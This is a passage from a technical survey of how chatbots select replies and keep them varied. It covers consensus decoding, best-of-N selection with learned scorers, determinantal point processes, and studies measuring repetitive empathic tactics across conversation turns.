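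AFEC-Talk's candidates have all followed a similar message, so popularity adds less. The email test also rewards predicting what people write, and people often write short, generic emails. Google's engineers did not want to suggest too many of those, so they lowered the scores of replies that were too general. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", this moved "Yes!" out of the top ten.

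Later work has used reply graphs mainly to support people in distress. *HEAL* (Welivita and Pu, 2022) describes a graph with 104,000 connections, in which each node carries one of 41 emotional states. It reports that the graph's replies were more diverse and empathetic than those of the comparison systems. *Knowledge-enhanced Mixed-initiative Dialogue System for Emotional Support Conversations* (2023) draws on four kinds of node from that graph: what users commonly ask, how they feel, what caused the problem, and common types of reply. It represents the user's message as a small graph of the same kind to look for similar cases. Here the graph helps a system understand the user's situation rather than choose between stored replies by their degree.

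### Consensus selection

A related rule for generative models is consensus selection, which researchers call minimum Bayes risk decoding. The model writes N replies to the same context, and a program picks the reply h that is most similar to the others on average:

score of h = (1/N) × Σ u(h, y)

The sum runs over the N replies y, and u measures the similarity of two replies. If each reply is a point in a network and each link is weighted by similarity, the winner is the reply with the highest total link weight, or weighted degree. If u is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, the rule picks the most frequent reply. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes that researchers often call it majority voting for this reason.

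A reply's degree in a reply graph counts how many other kinds of message it has followed, while consensus measures how closely it resembles the other replies to the same message. After a message about a birthday, "Happy birthday!" would easily win a consensus vote, although its degree might be low. In terms of the mutual information score, consensus favors replies that are likely given the message, and highest-degree choice favors replies that are likely in general.

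Consensus still favours safe replies. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) explains that a reply unlike the others is risky because it may be much better or much worse. Avoiding that risk makes sense when only one answer is correct, but in casual conversation it can also exclude the liveliest replies.

*Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) describes a retrieval system much like AFEC-Talk that also used consensus. To caption a photograph, the system found the most similar photographs in a collection of 82,783, each with five human captions, and picked the one of their captions that best agreed with the others. With 90 similar photographs, it scored 26.0 on BLEU, while an earlier system that took a random caption from the single nearest photograph scored 11.2.

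Much of that gap may come from searching 90 photographs instead of one, and BLEU also favours consensus. On the official test, a version of the consensus system had a BLEU score of 27.9, while human captions scored 21.7 because people phrase things in less typical ways. Human judges rated the consensus captions at least as good as human ones in 27.6% of cases, compared with 34.0% for a generative system with nearly the same BLEU score. AFEC-Talk's higher BLEU-2 under highest-degree choice is therefore weak evidence of quality.

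Devlin and colleagues also explain when consensus captions become generic. "A red car" is a better caption than "a car" if the car is red, but a much worse one if the car is blue. If the similar photographs show cars of many colours, the consensus caption will leave out the colour. Good replies to one message usually vary far more than captions of similar photographs, so consensus among replies should be even more likely to leave out details.

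*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) adapts consensus to today's language models. It links the candidates by the number of one-, two- and three-word sequences they share. It then splits the network at its weakest point, keeps the larger part, and repeats this until no clean split remains. From the final group, it picks the candidate with the highest weighted degree. The method adds little computation and needs no reward model.

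With 16 candidates from a Qwen model, the method solved 78.0% of mathematics problems, compared with 71.0% for a single attempt and 82.0% when a reward model chose the answer. On code, it raised the pass rate from 69.9% to 75.6%. With a Llama model, it raised mathematics accuracy from 38.8% to 49.3%, but a reward model reached 63.0%. Choosing the candidate with the lowest average uncertainty per word worked about as well, solving 78.0% of mathematics problems with Qwen and 48.0% with Llama. These tasks have correct answers, and wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so agreement among candidates suggests that an answer is correct. Choi and Li did not test conversation, where two very different replies can both be good.

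When a system has to offer several replies, choosing them by consensus tends to give near copies, since the replies closest to the centre resemble one another. In *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024) found that the top few translations were often almost identical. They added an adjustable penalty for similarity among the chosen texts. On translation from German and Russian, this method gave more varied outputs than beam search variants or sampling at the same average quality. A second method divides the candidates into groups and takes the central one from each. Either could supply a chatbot with distinct replies, though the researchers tested neither in conversation.

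Even when a system needs only one reply, consensus can fail if the good replies are of different kinds. Suppose a model writes three comforting replies and two questions. Replies of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and replies of different kinds 0.2. A sixth reply both comforts and asks a question, and has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others.

| Reply | Average similarity to the other five | The same, with similarities below 0.7 set to 0 |
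|---|---|---|
| Each comforting reply | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Each question | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Combined reply | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The ordinary rule picks the combined reply, though it is the only one of its kind. That may be fine here, since "Sorry to hear that, what happened?" sounds natural. Combining replies is worse in an example from *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025), where a customer-service model had to give either repair steps or a draft email to the shop, and ordinary consensus picked a reply that mixed the two.

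To see how common the problem is, Eikema and colleagues had a language model write 25 statements, 25 questions, 25 requests and 25 offers or promises in reply to each of 1,000 everyday conversations. They then checked whether the overall winner was also the consensus choice among replies of its own type. It was in 37% of cases with one similarity measure and 41% with another. Across all their data, which also included replies that differed in emotion or layout, the figures were 36% and 48%. Chance would give 4%, so the rule picks the consensus reply much more often than random choice would, but in most cases another reply of the same type was more representative. No one rated these replies, so the other reply was not necessarily better.

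They tried three remedies: ignoring low similarities, as in the last column above; choosing only within the largest group; and giving more weight to similarities between replies of the same type. A language model judged the results against GPT-4o's answers on MT-Bench, a set of varied instructions. Ignoring low similarities raised the win rate from 76.3% to 90.0% on single instructions. On instructions with a follow-up turn, which are closer to a conversation, ignoring low similarities lowered the rate from 71.3% to 70.0%, and the best remedy reached only 74.4%.

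## Choosing among candidates with a learned scorer

A learned scorer is a model trained, usually on human judgements, to check whether a reply suits the message. Highest-degree choice and consensus selection don't check this, since the first counts links and the second compares candidates with one another. The chatbot builds a pool of candidates, the scorer gives each a number, and the chatbot returns the one with the highest score. Researchers often call this best-of-N selection, where N is the size of the pool. The scorer is meant to remove the bad replies that come with the pool's variety.

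### A scorer against random choice

Sakaeda and Kawahara (2022), in *Generate, Evaluate, and Select*, built a system of this kind for Japanese. They trained a generator on 800,000 exchanges from Twitter and made three kinds of pool:

- The decoding pool holds seven replies to the message: one from greedy decoding, one from beam search and five from top-k sampling.
- The dialogue-act pool also holds seven. A further-trained generator accepts an instruction such as "Return a response of advice to the interlocutor" and writes one reply for each of six acts, plus one with no act specified.
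- The combined pool holds 49 replies, because the further-trained generator uses all seven decoding runs for each of the seven instructions.

The scorer was a version of BERT trained on 8,000 replies. Five crowd workers had rated each reply on a five-point scale for how engaging it was. For each of 2,000 new messages, the researchers then asked three workers which of two systems they would rather keep talking to.

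| Scorer's choice from | Compared with | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding pool (7) | Greedy reply | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Decoding pool (7) | Random choice from the same pool | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| Dialogue-act pool (7) | Random choice from the same pool | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Combined pool (49) | Random choice from the same pool | 73% | 14% | 13% |
| Combined pool (49) | Scorer's choice from the dialogue-act pool | 45% | 32% | 22% |
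| Combined pool (49) | Random choice from the decoding pool | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| Combined pool (49) | Scorer's choice from the decoding pool | 38% | 51% | 11% |

The scorer beat random choice in every pool, by margins far too large to be due to chance over 2,000 messages. Its biggest win, 73% to 14%, was due more to the pool than to the scorer. Many of the 49 candidates in that pool must have been poor, since even the top-ranked one only narrowly beat a random pick from the decoding pool.

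The two pools in the last row came from different generators, and the 49 candidates did not include the seven from the decoding pool, so the result does not show that a larger pool is worse. When both pools came from the same generator, the larger one won, 45% to 32%. Sakaeda and Kawahara attribute the larger pool's loss in the last row to the data used to train the dialogue-act generator further. A classifier had assigned the dialogue acts to half of the replies in that data, and a manual check found only about 70% of the labels correct.

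The gain did not come from the scorer simply preferring one decoding method. The five sampled replies made up 73% of its choices, close to the 71% expected from an even spread over the seven candidates. The scorer was also useful for replies unlike those it had learned from. When the researchers swapped the scorers of the two seven-reply pools, each still beat random choice, by 47% to 27% and 45% to 25%.

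### The size of the pool

A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent reply. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a scorer that ranks every reply correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N selection. A larger pool therefore makes the chosen reply worse only when the scorer ranks replies incorrectly, and it creates more chances for that to happen.

Suppose a pool has seven good replies and a developer adds 42 mediocre ones. The scorer scores nearly all of them correctly but overrates 2% of the mediocre ones so badly that they beat every good reply. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 42 is overrated is 1 − 0.98⁴², or 57%, so the chatbot would give a mediocre reply more often than a good one.

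*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality commonly rises with N at first and then falls. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the scorer's training labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Selection made the output worse once N exceeded 16. This threshold depends on the scorer and the task, but 16 is small enough to matter for a chatbot.

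A scorer also helps only if the candidates differ. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) varied the prompt for each attempt at a problem. Rewording the question produced similar attempts, so picking the best of them gained little. Prompts that strayed from the question produced varied but worse attempts. The gain was largest when prompts suggested different ideas that still fitted the task. The problems had checkable answers, so the useful range of variation may be wider in conversation.

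### Asking for different replies and then choosing

Lee and colleagues applied the two steps to small language models. Their dataset, o2mDial, starts from 500 everyday conversations in DailyDialog. Five language models each wrote one reply to every conversation, and the researchers corrected replies that were incoherent or not fluent. Another 100 conversations formed a test set.

The replies can differ less than their number suggests. In one conversation, a speaker announces discount tickets for a honeymoon package without naming the destination. The five models answer with the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. These replies have different meanings, but they all guess a destination.

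The researchers compared two ways of building a pool of candidate replies. One sampled the same request repeatedly, and the other prompted for replies one at a time, requiring each to differ from those before it. Five native English speakers counted how many of the five replies had different meanings and how many were coherent.

| Model | Different meanings, repeated sampling | Different meanings, prompting in turn | Coherent, repeated sampling | Coherent, prompting in turn |
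|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 1.89 | 3.70 | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| Llama2-7b | 2.33 | 4.58 | 4.73 | 4.85 |
| Llama2-13b | 2.67 | 4.66 | 4.88 | 4.89 |

Prompting in turn roughly doubled the number of meanings, and coherence did not fall for any model. However, this method needs five model calls for every turn of the conversation. Asking for all five replies in a single call, with three worked examples, gave 3.42, 4.30 and 4.44 different meanings, so one call achieves most of the gain.

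For the second step, annotators compared all ten pairs of the five replies to each context and marked the reply in each pair that they would prefer from a conversation partner. The researchers fine-tuned an existing preference model on these choices. Their best version was trained only on the half of the data that the original model had handled worst.

The table gives results on DailyDialog. Distinct-2 measures test-set diversity here. Coherence is the share of replies that an automatic judge labels coherent with the conversation.

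| Model and rule | Distinct-2 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, one ordinary reply | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| TinyLlama, random choice of five | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TinyLlama, trained scorer | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama2-7b, one ordinary reply | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Llama2-7b, random choice of five | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama2-7b, trained scorer | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Llama2-13b, one ordinary reply | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama2-13b, random choice of five | 0.77 | 0.80 |
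| Llama2-13b, trained scorer | 0.84 | 0.87 |

For Llama2-13b, random choice raised distinct-2 from 0.65 to 0.77 but lowered coherence from 0.85 to 0.80. Using the scorer to choose from the same kind of pool beat the ordinary reply on both measures. The pool provided most of the variety and the scorer most of the coherence. TinyLlama lost no coherence under random choice, perhaps because its ordinary replies were already weak.

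The scorer also raised distinct-2 above that of random choice for all three models, which is less expected. Lee and colleagues noticed that the replies it chose did more than acknowledge the last remark, often adding information or asking a question. Such replies tend to be tied to their context, so they share fewer word pairs with replies elsewhere. Reply length may also play a part, since it affects distinct-n and Lee and colleagues do not report it for each rule.

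The researchers then asked five people to compare replies chosen by the trained scorer with replies from other systems and pick the speaker they would rather talk to. Each person judged 60 pairs per comparison. The entries are the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the trained scorer.

| Model | Against one ordinary reply | Against random choice | Against the preference model before further training | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
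|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 85 / 9 / 6 | 76 / 16 / 18 | 57 / 20 / 23 | 26 / 44 / 30 |
| Llama2-7b | 74 / 18 / 8 | 58 / 25 / 17 | 47 / 27 / 23 | 28 / 48 / 24 |
| Llama2-13b | 50 / 33 / 17 | 51 / 24 / 25 | 42 / 30 / 28 | 37 / 40 / 23 |

Two entries contain a misprint. TinyLlama's figures against random choice add up to 110, and those for Llama2-7b against the original preference model add up to 97. Neither error is large enough to reverse a result.

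The scorer's win rate against random choice fell from 76% to 51% as the generator improved, since a wrong choice matters less when nearly every candidate is acceptable. With the largest model, the scorer still won half the judgements and lost a quarter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, roughly tied with the two smaller models and lost to Llama2-13b. The judges saw only one reply per conversation, so they may have favoured replies that end on a question, a habit that could become tiresome over a longer conversation.

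### Training on replies that people rejected

A scorer's training data can matter more than its design. Hedayatnia and colleagues had annotators mark which of several proposed replies suited each turn of a conversation with Alexa. Two existing scorers, one trained on Reddit and the other on technical-support chats, chose an appropriate reply 48% and 49% of the time. After training on the annotated replies, both reached about 65%, as did an ordinary BERT model with the same training.

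Training a scorer on artificial wrong replies does not reliably teach it to reject replies that are on topic but ask for something the user has just said. When a user says that their favourite band is the Arctic Monkeys, a scorer trained with random replies as the wrong ones picks "who is your favorite artist?" When another user says that their pet is a dog, a scorer trained with wrong replies similar to the real one picks "cool! what kind of pet?"

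Adding more artificial wrong replies improved the scorers up to a point, then made them worse, probably because some of the supposedly wrong replies were fine.

A scorer cannot help when none of the candidates is suitable. The annotators approved no candidate in 8,871 training turns, about half of the total. The researchers left such turns out of their test because the system always has to say something. These made up about 18% of the test turns, and counting them as failures would lower the best scorer's 65.9% to about 54%.

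Some developers train the scorer on what users do. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a chatbot app with records of 50 million partial conversations. The records include how many more messages the user sent and whether the user asked for a different reply. This signal needs no annotation, but it rewards replies that keep people typing, which may not be the replies they consider good.

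### Choosing a set of replies to show

Suggested replies in messaging apps pose a slightly different problem, because the user sees several candidates at once. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) describes the system in Skype. For "Want to meet up for lunch?", the three best-scoring suggestions might be "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok". Each is fine, but all three accept the invitation. "Sure", "Sorry I can't" and "What time?" would serve more users.

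Scoring replies one at a time cannot fix this, since each near copy deserves its high score. One remedy, maximal marginal relevance, builds the set one reply at a time. It adds the candidate with the highest value of

λ × quality − (1 − λ) × similarity to the replies already chosen

where λ sets the balance. Deb and colleagues used a faster version that compares each candidate with all the others. They measured defects, where judges found a suggestion incorrect, and duplicates, where at least two of the three suggestions meant the same.

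| Method | Defects | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring replies | 7.2% | 48.6% |
| With a filter for near-identical wording | 7.8% | 31.7% |
| Filter and weak similarity penalty | 8.3% | 29.7% |
| Filter and strong similarity penalty | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Filter and latent variable | 8.0% | 19.9% |

The filter removed a third of the duplicates with almost no downside. The similarity penalty removed more, but at its strongest setting it nearly doubled the original defect rate. The latent variable gave a better balance. For each message, the program draws 300 random values, uses each one to pick a reply, and keeps the replies picked most often. It picks only from the 15 candidates that the ordinary scorer ranks highest, which keeps irrelevant replies out. In live use, this method raised the click rate by 5% over the filter alone.

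*Smart Reply* reports similar evidence from Google's email system, which shows at most one reply per purpose. Clicks fell by about 7.5% when the engineers switched off the diversity step. This result comes from real users, but it applies to a menu, where one suitable suggestion out of three is enough.

Methods that diversify after the search can only choose from the shortlist it returns. *End-to-End Autoregressive Retrieval via Bootstrapping for Smart Reply Systems* found that this shortlist often held only near copies, so no good set could be chosen from it. Its model therefore chooses each suggestion based on the message and the suggestions already chosen. The researchers trained the model on reply sets found by a slow offline search. Its suggestions were 5% to 18% more relevant and 0.5% to 63% more diverse than those of the best earlier method on each of three datasets.

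### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process scores a whole set at once. It gives each set a probability proportional to a determinant like the one that *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* uses as a diversity reward, except that the quality of each reply also counts. For two replies with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the determinant is

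q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s²)

Suppose "Sure" has a quality of 0.9, "No problem!" 0.8 and "Sorry I can't" 0.5. The two acceptances have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.3 to the refusal.

| Pair | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" and "No problem!" | 0.07 | 8% |
| "Sure" and "Sorry I can't" | 0.41 | 49% |
| "No problem!" and "Sorry I can't" | 0.36 | 43% |

Choosing by quality alone would always show the first pair. The process shows it one time in twelve.

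Song, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Neural Conversation Model with Diversity Net Using Determinantal Point Processes*, tested this idea in a Chinese chatbot. One version ran beam search and then reranked the finished replies. Another applied the determinantal point process at every word, so that the search kept candidates with different openings. Three annotators rated the top reply to each of 100 messages from 0 to 2, marked stock phrases, and counted the distinct meanings among the top ten replies.

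| Method | Quality | Stock phrases | Distinct meanings in ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.59 | 55% | 2.9 |
| Reranking after the search | 0.61 | 31% | 6.4 |
| Selection during the search | 0.93 | 7% | 8.3 |
| Selection during the search, with a further filter on words | 1.44 | 5% | 8.7 |

Variety and quality rose together, as they did in several other experiments that started from a poor chatbot. Selecting during the search worked much better than reranking, because a finished beam contains few good alternatives. Song, Tian and colleagues (2017) had already applied maximal marginal relevance at each step of the search in *Diversifying Neural Conversation Model with Maximal Marginal Relevance*. Stock phrases among the top ten replies fell from 57% to 16%, and average quality rose from 0.70 to 0.79, though annotators agreed only weakly in that test.

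*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) applies the method to current language models. It samples a pool of a few hundred outputs and picks ten, using likelihood to measure quality and embeddings to measure similarity. On open-ended text, searching for the single best set increased diversity with almost no loss of likelihood. Drawing sets at random did worse than the simple method of sorting the pool into ten clusters and taking the most likely text from each.

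On school mathematics problems, the strongest emphasis on diversity lowered the share of correct solutions among the ten from 68% to 50%. The chance that at least one was correct fell only from 92.5% to 91.5%. That loss may be acceptable if the user sees all ten, but a chatbot that gave one at random would be wrong 50% of the time instead of 32%.

The scorer can also choose only from the candidates in its pool. In a test with ambiguous database questions, the pools contained at most 42% of the valid interpretations, and selection recovered about half of those.

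### When the scorer brings back sameness

Best-of-N selection picks the scorer's favourite reply whenever it is in the pool, and a larger pool is more likely to contain it. Suppose the generator produces a certain follow-up question 5% of the time and the scorer rates it above everything else. The user sees that question 5% of the time with one sample, 30% with 7, 56% with 16, and 92% with 49. With 49 samples, users see little variety even though the generator is unchanged.

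*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a general limit on the distance between the distribution of the selected replies and that of the generator. With N candidates, the distance is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.1 for seven candidates and 2.9 for 49. The limit rises slowly with N but has no ceiling, so a scorer trained on human preferences can narrow a chatbot's answers without any preference training of the generator.

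The narrowing affects candidate diversity first. Test-set diversity can persist because the highest-scoring reply differs from one context to the next. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) measured the share of distinct words over a whole test set, in text from Llama 3.1 8B that carried a hidden statistical mark. Choosing the better of two outputs raised that share slightly, from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one kind of mark and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another. Choosing between two candidates is a mild test, since it can at most double the probability of any reply. Lee and colleagues found a larger rise with five candidates.

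Choosing replies with a learned scorer reduces diversity across a test set when the scorer overrates a kind of reply that fits almost any context. In an example from Sakaeda and Kawahara, someone remarks that a phone charge runs out quickly. A reply that repeated the remark scored 3.4, and one that suggested replacing the battery scored 3.3, though the researchers thought the suggestion was better. Repeating a remark is always relevant, so almost any pool of candidates will include a reply that does so, and a scorer that slightly overrates such replies can keep choosing them.

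One way to keep some variety is soft selection, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(score / τ), where τ works like a temperature. In another example from Sakaeda and Kawahara, three replies to a lover of Taiwanese tea scored 3.9, 3.8 and 3.6. Best-of-N selection always returns the first. With τ at 0.1, soft selection would return them about 71%, 26% and 3% of the time. A gap of 0.1 on a five-point scale is probably within the scorer's error, so the user would lose little. A high τ would make the choice nearly random and bring back bad replies.

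## Repetition from one turn to the next, and how users respond

Most tests of chatbots score one reply at a time, so they cannot show whether a chatbot repeats itself from turn to turn. A reply that restates someone's problem, sympathises and offers advice may be what that person needs after a bad day. If the next five replies follow the same plan, each may still score well, but turn-to-turn diversity is low and the conversation becomes monotonous.

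### Popular replies that share a template

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues collected replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three language models wrote some of the replies, and people with a background in psychology wrote the others. Raters found the models' replies more empathic, with average scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies.

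Annotators then marked which of ten tactics each reply used, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the problem, giving advice, asking a question or sharing a similar experience. People and models both used between five and six different tactics per reply, but the models chose nearly the same ones each time. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased the post in every reply and gave advice in 96% of them. None of the models shared an experience, while people did in 17% of replies.

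Most model replies also followed a predictable order, beginning with paraphrasing and validation, sometimes adding a word of sympathy or encouragement, and then turning to advice and information. This pattern matched 88% to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones. A longer version matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and covered most of the text in those replies.

The researchers found the pattern by searching these same replies, which makes a close match more likely. On new replies from three newer models, the longer version of the pattern matched 60% to 83%. The researchers also set a word limit for the models but not for the people, which may have made the models' replies more uniform. Someone who receives only one such reply can't tell that it follows a template, and the ratings suggest that people like the template.

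### Tactic stickiness

Zhan and colleagues applied the same ten tactics to whole conversations. They define the stickiness of a tactic as the probability that it appears in a turn, given that it appeared in the same speaker's previous turn:

stickiness = p(tactic in this turn | tactic in the previous turn)

Suppose a supporter validates a feeling and gives advice in one turn, gives advice and information in the next, and asks a question in the third. The first two turns contain four tactics that could recur in the following turn, counting advice twice. Only the first turn's advice does, so the stickiness is 1/4, or 0.25.

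The researchers compared 50 emotional-support conversations between people with 322 between users and a language model. Trained classifiers labelled the tactics in each sentence. The table also shows two measures of similarity between successive turns.

| Supporter | Overlap in word pairs | Similarity in meaning | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
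| GPT-4 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

Measuring word overlap detected some of the models' repetition, but measuring similarity in meaning did not, probably because successive replies to someone with one problem are all about that problem, whether the supporter asks about it or gives advice.

Stickiness also rises with the number of tactics in each reply. If a supporter chose tactics without regard to the previous turn, stickiness would roughly equal the share of the ten tactics that an average reply uses. The human supporters wrote about 21 words per turn and used two tactics, so chance would give 0.20. In a later test, a small language model wrote 70 words and used 4.5 tactics, so chance would give 0.45. Their measured scores were 0.27 and 0.51, both only slightly above chance. Much of the gap between people and models may therefore come from long replies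 that use several tactics. The two sets of conversations also involved different people with different problems, and all three models in the table are now old.

Users rated their experience after 69 of the conversations. They were less willing to use the chatbot again after conversations with higher stickiness (rank correlation −0.287). This is modest evidence that repetition puts people off. The researchers computed eight correlations between two measures of variety and four ratings, and only this one was significant. If the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result by luck would be about one in three. The other three correlations with stickiness were also negative but weaker, from −0.16 to −0.18. The rating records only what users said they would do. Harder problems might also explain the correlation, by leading to both more repeated advice and less satisfaction.

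### Rewarding a change of tactic

Zhan and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, to vary their tactics. They sampled eight replies to each conversation and scored each one with this reward:

reward = quality + Σ Q(k) × log [Q(k) / P(k)]

The quality score comes from a reward model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies. Q(k) is the share of tactic k in the new reply, and P(k) is its share in the previous supporter turn. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two turns use the same mix of tactics and grows as the mixes become more different. The program adds 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero, and rescales both parts of the reward to between 0 and 1.

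Suppose the previous turn had one sentence of validation and one of advice. A new reply with the same mix has a divergence of 0. A reply with one sentence of advice and one question has a divergence of 0.80, and a reply with a question and a paraphrase has a divergence of 1.60.

The researchers also tried a reward for breadth, the entropy of the tactics within one reply. This reward would treat the three replies in the example as equal, since each uses two tactics. A language model rated empathy from 1 to 5, and it agreed with expert raters about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

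| Training | Empathy, 1.7B | Stickiness, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Stickiness, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| None, but the prompt lists tactics already used | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Quality | 4.42 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Quality and varied word choice | 4.38 | 0.63 | 4.58 | 0.57 |
| Quality and change from the previous turn | 4.54 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Quality and breadth within a reply | 3.56 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 0.86 |
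| All of quality, change and breadth | 4.25 | 0.64 | 4.08 | 0.72 |

With the reward for change, the 4B model became more empathic and less repetitive. Its replies used about as many tactics as before (4.67 against 4.65), so the drop in stickiness came from varying them between turns. Training the 1.7B model on quality alone raised its stickiness to 0.65, and the reward for change only brought it back to its starting level. In both models, nearly all the gain in empathy came from the quality reward.

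Rewarding the models for using a wide range of tactics made their replies worse. They learned to put almost nine of the ten tactics into every reply, which made repetition from one turn to the next unavoidable. They also talked far more about themselves, because sharing an experience counts as a tactic, and their empathy scores fell below those of the untrained models.

A prompt that listed the tactics already used and told the model to prefer others lowered stickiness to 0.40 on both models without training, but it improved empathy much less. Verbalized sampling also lowered stickiness, but it made the replies less empathic.

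The empathy scores need some caution because the judge apparently gives higher scores to long, explicit sympathy. The human supporters scored 2.90, below every model, with replies about one eighth as long as those of the trained models. The 4B model with the reward for change rose from 1.64 to 4.86 on the part of the scale that measures encouraging the other person to say more. A score so close to the maximum implies that nearly every reply invited the user to go on, which could itself become repetitive.

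### When a chatbot follows its own replies

In the training experiment, every test reply followed turns written by a human supporter, because the next message in each recorded conversation answered that supporter and would make no sense after a different reply. The researchers decided against a live test because it would have required people to share distressing experiences with an experimental system. The results therefore show that a model can vary its tactics after someone else's turn, but not whether it can do the harder task of varying them after a series of its own turns.

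*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble. If a model answers each turn by drawing from the same distribution q, the probability that two of its answers match is

Σ q(answer)²

with the sum running over all possible answers. In the earlier example of three coffee jokes, two draws match 39% of the time without typicality bias, and 85% of the time when the bias raises the share of the most likely joke to 92%. The narrowing of answers to one request thus leads to repetition within a conversation, at least for a model that ignores what it has already said.

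Real chatbots read their earlier replies, which could help them avoid repetition but can also encourage it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 729 replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations. It judged that 14% of the replies wrongly carried over content or style from an earlier one. The most common fault was continuing in the old direction after the user had asked for something else. In an example from a smaller model, a user asked for reflections on a piece of code and received another version of the code.

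The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 faults of the three most common kinds disappeared. Some would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, but the loss of all 96 suggests that the content of the earlier replies mattered more than the length of the conversation. Shortening each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary made new replies about 25% shorter, and a model judge often preferred them. When models could see the full replies, they tended to repeat what they had already covered. Most of these conversations concerned tasks such as coding, mathematics and writing, so the effect on small talk could differ.

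Repetition can also build up when no person is there to change the subject. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) had two models reply to each other from a variety of opening sentences. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing text similar to what they received. The 50-token limit on each reply cut off some sentences and may have contributed to the repetition.

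### Controlling repetition, specificity and questions

Well before the current models, researchers had found that repetition spoils whole conversations. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues had crowd workers rate their own six-turn conversations with 28 versions of a chatbot, with more than 100 workers rating each version. The chatbot was a small neural network with beam search, trained on chats in which each speaker plays a character. By an automatic count, 47% of the word pairs in its replies had appeared in its earlier replies, compared with 5% for people.

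To reduce repetition, the researchers lowered the score of any word that would recreate an earlier word pair, and barred the chatbot from reusing content words. They then added one control that favoured rarer words, to make replies more specific, and another that set how often the chatbot asked questions. For the second, they trained the model on examples labelled with a target share of questions, which let them choose the share for a whole conversation.

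| Version | Avoids repetition (1–3) | Enjoyable to talk to (1–4) | Interesting (1–4) | Makes sense (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.14 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 3.40 |
| With repetition control | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.96 | 3.68 |
| The same, with words about as rare as people's | 2.95 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.63 |
| The same, with much rarer words | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.91 |
| Repetition control, with questions in 66% of replies | 2.88 | 3.07 | 2.97 | 3.53 |
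| Human partner | 2.90 | 3.31 | 3.23 | 3.84 |

Controlling repetition helped by far the most, raising the enjoyment score by about four standard errors if each version had 100 raters. It improved every aspect of the conversation, including how much sense the replies made. The further gains from questions (0.18) and rarer words (0.10) are about 1.4 and 0.8 standard errors, so either could be due to chance. Pushing the chatbot towards much rarer words produced nonsense and undid most of the benefit.

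Two results from See and colleagues suggest that the way people judge a chatbot changes the verdict, though the study did not have people rate single replies for comparison. Before the main test, the researchers checked 100 examples themselves and picked a setting that kept replies closer in meaning to the user's last message, because the chatbot then ignored the user less often. After full conversations, crowd workers rated that version slightly worse at listening than the one without the setting (3.27 against 3.37) and worse at making sense (3.49 against 3.73). The researchers suspect that the workers were more tolerant of generic replies than they themselves were, and less tolerant of odd ones. Different people made the two judgements, so conversation length may not explain the disagreement.

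Workers who chatted with the chatbot rated a version that used rarer words than people do only slightly more interesting than the version with repetition control alone (3.06 against 2.96). When other workers read finished conversations from both versions side by side, 84% found the one with rarer words more interesting. The researchers think the workers who chatted may have been rating the task of getting to know a stranger more than the chatbot.

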